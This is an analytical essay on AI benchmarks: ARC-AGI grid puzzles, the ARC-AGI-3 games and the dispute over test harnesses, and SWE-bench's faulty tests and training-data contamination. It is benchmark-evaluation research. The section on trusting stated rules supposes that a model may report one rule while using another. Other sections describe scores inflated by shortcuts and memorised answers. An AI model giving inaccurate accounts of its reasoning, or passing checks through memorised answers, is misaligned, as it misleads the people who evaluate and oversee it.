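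Suppose the intended rule is to output the middle number in a row, but Claude's rule is to output the number that appears only once, or the second smallest if no number repeats. Both rules fit an example that turns 2 2 5 2 2 into 5 and another that turns 1 4 7 into 4. Both also return 6 for the test row 3 6 9, so Claude's answer counts as correct. If the designer had swapped the first two colours to make the row 6 3 9, the correct answer would be 3, but Claude's rule would still return 6. A person who sees the numbers as coloured cells would find both versions equally easy.

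Extra test inputs do not always expose a shortcut. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude picked the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of its own bounding box. That rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test inputs. In another puzzle, only two outputs were plausible, so a solver that missed the principle would still be right about half the time.

Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules incorrect, and some of their labels are debatable. For a puzzle about containment, Gemini checked whether the empty area next to a cell connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers list this as a shortcut, but having no path to the edge is a reasonable general definition of being enclosed that would work in many other settings. The shortcuts that rely on colour numbers are much clearer failures, because the numbers mean nothing outside the encoding.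 Solving a puzzle this way gives no reason to expect success on any other kind of task, and the argument from puzzles to general capability requires such a reason.

People might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility weakens the comparison between people and models. It matters less for the study's main claim, which is about what one can infer from a model's high score on digit grids.

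A small follow-up experiment suggests that the digits also matter on ARC itself. The researchers replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&" and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version. On ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in the other. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The researchers conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual encoding. That is plausible, but a model may also find rows of punctuation harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC, and the experiment tested only one model.

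### When a wrong grid hides the right rule

With image input, by contrast, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid, and Gemini had the widest gap, with 23.5% for rules and 5.8% for grids. The models often misjudged the grid's size, placed objects slightly off, or confused colours. The researchers counted such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

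Being able to run Python helped o3 most, raising its accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, apparently because the model used image-processing libraries to read the grids. Python made no such difference with text input.

A low score on images therefore understates how often these models grasp the rule. But the rules they stated were also worse with images, where o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of inputs, compared with 57% for text. Perception may therefore not be the whole problem, although misreading a grid can also lead to a wrong rule, and the study cannot fully separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

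### How far a stated rule can be trusted

A model may state one rule and use another. To check for this, the team compared each stated rule with the grid that accompanied it, and the two matched in 92% to 98% of the cases the team could judge. This rules out stated rules that are unrelated to the answer. The check is less helpful for correct grids, because an intended and an unintended rule can produce the same grid, and a model could have used either one and stated the other.

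The rules also vary from run to run. Across three runs on 48 of the test inputs, total accuracy hardly changed, but each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. The study's percentages therefore describe tendencies, and a rule from one run is weak evidence of how a model would approach the same puzzle in another. The study also used easy puzzles and medium effort at most, and harder ARC puzzles may leave less room for shortcuts.

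*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal states of models with public parameters after they have read the examples for different puzzles. In Qwen3.5-27B, a puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation in up to 73% of comparisons (chance is 50%). At the same point in the network, the figure for puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept was about 65%. The grouping by operation held up when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent something general about what a puzzle requires, though its representations match the designers' concepts less closely than they match the operations. It remains unknown whether the model uses these representations to produce its answers.

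### Tests with newer models

No one appears to have sorted the rules stated by the leading models of 2026 in the same way, but two newer studies are relevant to the same question.

Mondorf and colleagues also wrote a program that generates ConceptARC-style puzzles, and used it to make 1,600 new ones with ten test inputs each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models they tested, got 63.5% of the new grids correct, compared with a score of 86.7% on the original ConceptARC. They had judged the new puzzles no harder than the originals, which have been public since 2023, so contamination may explain part of the difference.

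The same model solved at least one of the ten inputs for 93% of the new puzzles, and all ten for only 23%. Partial rules and shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in applying the correct rule. A solver that knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would solve all ten inputs on about 60% of puzzles (0.95^10). That is still far above 23%, so mistakes at that rate would explain only part of the shortfall.

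*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is a broader test, covering the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. It asks a model to use each puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five new input-output pairs follow it, invent a valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the correct output grid for 89% of the puzzles and passed all five tests on 58%. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid for 88% but passed all five tests on only 38%. GPT-5.4 scored 84% and 47%.

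Much of this fall occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A fairer comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Giving it five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it was given one kind of test five times. Testing different uses of a rule therefore exposes more weaknesses than repeating one kind of test, but the difference is modest.

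The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have correctly written as programs. In pooled results from five models, a model that had written a correct program still misjudged about 7% of the candidate pairs and got about 16% of its own invented pairs wrong. But each test ran in a fresh session, so the model could not see its program. Some of these contradictions may come from the same run-to-run variation that appeared in the 2025 study.

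On 50 new handmade puzzles, output accuracy ranged from 17% to 64%, and no model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the puzzles. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and the new puzzles may be harder than the public ones; the team checked their difficulty only informally, on its own members. Even so, Claude scored 19 points higher than Gemini on the new puzzles but slightly lower on the public ones, so scores on public ARC puzzles are a poor guide to which model will do better with unfamiliar rules.

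## ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games and the effect of the test set-up

In a grid puzzle, the solver sees all the evidence at once and always has to produce an output grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win in as few moves as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark's design, calls this ability "agentic intelligence" and divides it into four parts: exploring, modelling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning and carrying out moves.

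### How the games work

At each turn the player sees a frame, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and takes one action. The available actions vary by game and are drawn from five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. People see the frame as a picture, while models receive it as text.

One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player does not know which coloured cells are walls, guards or exits, and can find out only by making moves and watching what changes. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic interaction. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

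The designers again allowed only core knowledge, which here includes basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. They left out letters, digits, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined end to end. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, with some leeway for the opening levels.

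Twenty-five games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. Official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize built the hidden games mostly from mechanics that do not appear in the public set, to make overfitting harder than it was with the grid puzzles.

### The scoring rule

For every level that a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the model used, and squares the result:

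Level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the level score is 0.1 squared, or 1%. A program that tries everything will eventually finish some levels, and squaring the ratio keeps its score on them low. In official runs, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. The model in this example would be stopped at 50 moves and score zero. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore about 4% in practice.

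Only actions in the game count as moves. A model can reason for any length of time between them, so the score reflects how much experience of a game the model needs but doesn't measure how much computing it uses.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human move count on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five but needs twice as many moves as the human scores only 25%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

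ARC Prize changed two parts of this rule soon after the launch. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could earn more than 100%. In the paper's April revision, the baseline is the median number of moves among players who completed the level, or the higher of the middle two if the number of players is even. A level can now earn up to 115%, so a level finished in few moves can make up for one that took many in the same game, but a game still cannot earn more than 100%. (The formula as printed would allow 132% for a level, because it also squares the ceiling.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, also describes the baseline as the median.

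A model's score depends a good deal on the choice of human baseline. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 40 and 60 moves, and a model needs 60. The model scores (24 ÷ 60)², or 16%, against the second-best person and (30 ÷ 60)², or 25%, against the median.

### Why people solve every game without scoring 100%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which follows from how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It sent rejected games back to their developers. A game can therefore count as solvable even if eight of its ten testers failed it, although many games were finished by six or more.

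The average person's score is much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Some commentators have assumed a far higher score, including Alberto, whose newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* says that humans reliably score above 90%.

The scoring rule makes an average human score well below 100% likely, although OpenAI did have a reason to welcome a low figure, because its own model had done badly. People score zero on levels they don't finish, and those who gave up on a level don't count towards its baseline. About half of those who finish use more moves than the median, and their scores fall further because the ratio of baseline moves to actual moves is squared. Someone who completes every level with one and a half times the baseline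 number of moves scores 44%.

A score of 100% therefore means finishing every game at about the pace of the typical successful player. That is a reasonable target for a machine, but a much higher standard than an average person's performance.

### The best scores from March to November 2026

No leading model reached 1% at launch. Under the revised rule, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed in the next few months, with scores of 0.43% and 1.5% according to Alberto. Scores then rose very quickly.

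| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | not stated |

The Standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal set-up, the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, does not list the harness for each score. Its 99.95% score for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the other scores near 100% may also depend on those memory features. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026)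 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% and that ARC Prize confirmed the result.

On the same list, a model's score on the grid puzzles is a poor guide to its score on the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher than Inkling on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may account for part of this spread. Still, these results weaken the claim that learning new grid puzzles represents learning new skills in general, because the skill often failed to carry over to the same designers' next test, which relies on much the same core knowledge.

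### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize wanted official scores to reflect the model's ability, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. At launch it gave every model the same short prompt and no extra tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model only that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a score on those games could be worthless.

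Before the launch, ARC Prize paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested these harnesses on the whole public set. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% in both cases. ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games, and The Decoder reported the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one.

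This reading fits the paper's details poorly, because TR87 is not one of the three games the paper names as the harness builders' targets. If the builders had not seen TR87, their harness worked on one new game and failed on another. That would show that a harness can be unreliable, a weaker conclusion than ARC Prize's. The TR87 result also shows that a model could play well from the text version of the frames, at least in that game.

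In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official set-up was distorting the scores. Its researchers looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, had played and found two problems.

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the thinking that led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.
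- Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most about 42 frames, and in a longer game the model forgot what it had seen at the start.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

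The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, which comes from different games. With ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the 38.3% does not show that it is better than Opus 5. OpenAI also did not run Opus 5 with similar settings.

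Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he called general settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He conceded that different settings for different companies raise "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly. This rule seems sensible, though outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company improved a general feature with these games in mind. The paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

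ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both approaches in September. The results on the semi-private games are listed below by reasoning level, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
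| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in that harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. It also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since these scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

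The bottom row is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, but the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long record may have been the larger benefit. Surprisingly, Astra also did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. Chance may also play a part, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score.

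ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. It defends the Standard harness by arguing that the harness supplies everything a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. In its notes on one game with adjustable coloured mechanisms, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a shorthand it had made up during play.

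Keeping good notes is a useful ability, but a low score in the Standard harness can't show whether a model failed to understand the game or understood it and then lost track of its reasoning. People in the human tests had no notepad either, but they kept their memory between moves. The Provider Adapter harness therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions.

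### Strong mathematics and a 7.8% game score

The dispute started with two contrasting results from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks, but it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish in a few minutes. Alberto asked how a model that works on research mathematics could solve fewer than one in ten games that he and his readers could beat.

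The 7.8% score depends on how many moves the model used as well as which levels it finished, so it is not the share of games solved. A model that finished every level using 3.6 times as many moves as a human would score about the same. But ARC Prize finds that the best models tend either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as people, or not to understand it at all. A low score from such a model is therefore probably due mostly to levels it never finished.

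One explanation is a gap in ability. A model working on a mathematical conjecture is given the goal and can draw on a vast literature. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, it has to discover the goal and can get the relevant information only by acting. A system might be excellent at the first kind of problem and poor at the second. OpenAI's examples of its model succeeding at other games don't rule this out. Pokémon FireRed is old and thoroughly documented, and Slay the Spire 2, though released after the model's training data ended, is the sequel to a well-known game.

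The other explanation is that the set-up hid an ability the model had. Long proofs build on earlier steps, but the official harness discarded the model's earlier thinking after each move. OpenAI's test supports this explanation, though how much of the gap it accounts for depends on the standard of comparison. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.7 points below the estimated human average on the public games. The two settings closed 25 of those points, or 72%, but only 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

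Neither explanation is enough alone. The set-up cannot account for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, because both models played with the Standard harness. The models themselves must differ, though part of the difference may only be that Astra took better notes. But the set-up does account for nearly all of the points Astra still lacked. Most likely, GPT-5.6 Sol was noticeably weaker than an average tester at learning unfamiliar games, and the harness made it look far weaker than it was.

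This suggests that failure on an ARC test can be hard to interpret. Much of the shortfall behind the 7.8% score came from a decision about how to store text, but a reader in July 2026 could reasonably have taken the score as a sign that leading models lacked some basic human ability to learn.

### Training for this kind of game

A better score might also come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize says Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30.16% because stronger logical reasoning lets the model explore and plan more independently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have trained the model on games of the same type. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

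Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to about 30%. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. A single private benchmark is weak evidence, though Opus 5's ability to state the rules before playing does suggest that it had seen a very similar game.

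Narrow solvers are a concern here too. ARC Prize held a preview competition in 2025 with three hidden games. The winning entry, a small image-processing network that learned which actions change the screen, scored 12.58%. No language model came close to that score on the full benchmark at launch, although its games were different from those in the preview. The official leaderboard excludes systems built for ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize cannot inspect the training data of commercial models.

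In its testing policy, ARC Prize proposes to watch for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games over time. A gap between those scores will be difficult to interpret until ARC Prize settles which set is harder, because its own documents conflict. According to the paper, the private games are significantly harder, but according to the policy, the public games are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the official harness fit the paper's account.

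### ARC Prize's verdict on a full score

OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". By the ARC-AGI-3 paper's definition, a system beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human action efficiency on private games it sees for the first time. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says this surprised it, because before the launch it had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games they could finish.

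Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of experience and prior knowledge, not money, so this expense does not count against Astra under his definition, but it matters to anyone who wants to use such a model in place of a person.

Models that improved on the games did not always improve elsewhere. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. According to TecStudio, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and users complained that it repeated steps and stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions. User complaints are weak evidence, and an index can miss real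 progress. But if the games measured a broad ability to learn, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in the same harness should have come with some gain on a broad index.

In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* released data on 458 participants and presented it as evidence that general intelligence had not arrived: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." When Astra closed the gap five months later, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but repeated its position from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

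The two positions are consistent if success at the games, like success at the grid puzzles, is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it says that ARC-AGI-3 is tightly bounded in scope and format. Each game's rules are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. The goals are closed, meaning that every level has a winning state the software can recognise. ARC Prize says that such games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

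## SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software

SWE-bench takes its tasks from ordinary programming work, whereas ARC-AGI's designers invent tasks that should look unfamiliar to any model. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected that existing coding tests mostly posed self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. They wanted models to repair large programs that people use.

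### How a bug report becomes a task

GitHub is a website where developers store and discuss code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Users open issues to report bugs or request features. Developers submit solutions as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the program.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

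The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. On average the issue has 195 words, the repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the developer's own fix changed 33 of them. The model never sees that fix or the tests that decide the result, which fall into two groups:

- Some tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it. They check whether the model has solved the problem.
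- Others passed both before and after. They check whether the model has broken something else.

The model has to pass all of the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example where the testing works well. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a function crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test runs the function on that input and checks the result, so any correct repair should pass.

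The same post describes a much less fair task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user noticed that the "copy" setting in TfidfVectorizer, a tool that turns text into numbers, had no effect, and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the setting work. The developer instead added a warning that the setting was out of date, with wording that came from a discussion the model cannot see. The hidden test requires that exact wording, including the version numbers 0.22 and 0.24, so a model that makes the setting work fails the task.

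### The Verified subset

To remove tasks like this one, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either measure, or reported another major problem. The reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as unclear and 61.1% as having unfair tests. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version.

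GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of quick tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had mainly removed unfair tasks.

### Broader than ARC-AGI, or only more realistic

A SWE-bench task requires a model to understand a complaint written in ordinary language, find the few relevant lines in a very large program, work out the cause, and change the code without breaking the rest. This usually takes many steps, and unlike a solved grid puzzle, the result is something that real users wanted.

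However, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, showed that the tasks closely resemble one another. Nearly half of Verified comes from one repository, the web framework Django, so a model that could repair only Django would score 46%. Willison, a programmer and blogger, lists 231 tasks from Django, 75 from SymPy, and only one from Flask, another web framework.

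Most of the tasks are also small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. These estimates may be too low. When the research organisation METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are too few to be sure. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% add features and 4% reorganise existing code. Raykar reports in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* that the median solution is four lines long.

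The filtering that made Verified fairer also made it less like everyday work. Its issues are clearly written and have a well-defined solution, while engineers often have to find out what someone wants before they can build it. Raykar regards this, along with writing secure code that others can maintain, as most of what matters in software engineering, but the tests do not measure these skills.

SWE-bench is therefore more realistic than ARC-AGI but not clearly broader. Each task draws on more abilities than an ARC-AGI puzzle does, including language and accumulated knowledge, which Chollet left out on purpose. But all the tasks are software engineering in Python, and a high score may not carry over even to other programming languages. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a collection of similar tasks in many languages, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 Python tasks and 15% of 60 Go tasks.

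Brand and Denain say that if models saturated SWE-bench Verified, it would be strong evidence that they can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python repositories by themselves. This conclusion is modest, but it requires a much shorter inference than the one from grid puzzles to general capability, because the tasks are examples of the work being measured. The inference still depends on the tests being fair and the models not having seen the answers.

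### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the original tasks. A retrieval program chose which files it saw, and it could not search the repository itself. At one of the size limits tested, the program missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Later models worked as agents that could search the code, run it and revise their changes over many steps. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score on Verified of 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

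Some of the progress came from better harnesses. By August 2024, GPT-4's results on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that the models Epoch retested after a major upgrade in February 2026 did significantly better. Epoch changed its harness, the computing environments and the output limits at the same time, so the harness may not explain all of the improvement. *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that developers often tune their harnesses on SWE-bench tasks, and that reporting only the best of several runs can overstate a model's ability. A published score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, as it does for ARC-AGI-3's games.

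### OpenAI's audit of the hardest tasks

As progress slowed, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be faulty.

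- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the issue never mentions. A correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue did not request. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.
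- The remaining 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it checked were faulty, but it checked only tasks that o3 had trouble solving. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500 in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly gives 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of that.

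Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, found 14 invalid, and extrapolated from there. OpenAI's figure is probably better because its audit used more reviewers and covered more tasks. But the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, where one would expect to find tests so weak that they accept a wrong fix.

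### Evidence that models had seen the fixes

OpenAI also found that models' output included details about the tasks that could not have come from the issue or the code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the issue does not ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

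To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the original fix to another Django issue after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many.

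Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the extent of leakage. They gave models a task's number and a few pieces of the issue, without any code, and had experts judge whether the replies contained details missing from the prompt. Each model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the actual fix or the tests. The lower figure is more convincing because a model can sometimes guess from an issue which file needs changing.

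They then disguised the repositories. Their software renamed files and functions throughout the code shown to the model (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered the code, rewrote the part near the fault and reworded the issue, but left the program's behaviour unchanged. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue made little difference. In one Django task, the model reached the same fix in both versions but needed 217 actions in the disguised repository and 37 in the original.

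Renaming might lower scores by making code harder to read. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at exactly 17.27%. This supports their explanation but is weak evidence, because the model solved only 19 of the tasks. On Verified, the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss on the new tasks would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

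Familiarity with a repository is also different from remembering the answers. An engineer who works on Django every day would slow down too if someone renamed everything in it, and no one would call that knowledge cheating. But a model's familiarity with the repositories in Verified limits what its score can show about code it has never seen, including most companies' private code.

### How the two kinds of error interact

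Tests that reject correct fixes make a model's score too low, and contamination makes it too high. These errors can't be relied on to cancel, because they affect different models by different amounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the 500 tasks are faulty. Model A was not trained on any of the answers. It solves 90% of the 420 sound tasks and fails all the faulty ones, so it scores 378 out of 500, or 75.6%. Model B solves only 80% of the sound tasks, which is 336, but has memorized the hidden requirements of 50 faulty ones. It scores 386, or 77.2%, and ranks above Model A despite being worse at programming.

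This distortion gets worse as scores rise, because once models can solve most of the sound tasks, almost all the remaining points are in the faulty ones. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the six months before the audit. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training, and it stopped reporting them.

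OpenAI may have a strategic motive for criticizing the benchmark, as The Decoder suggests, because contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But its evidence also counts against its own model, and outsiders can check the published examples against the original fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro

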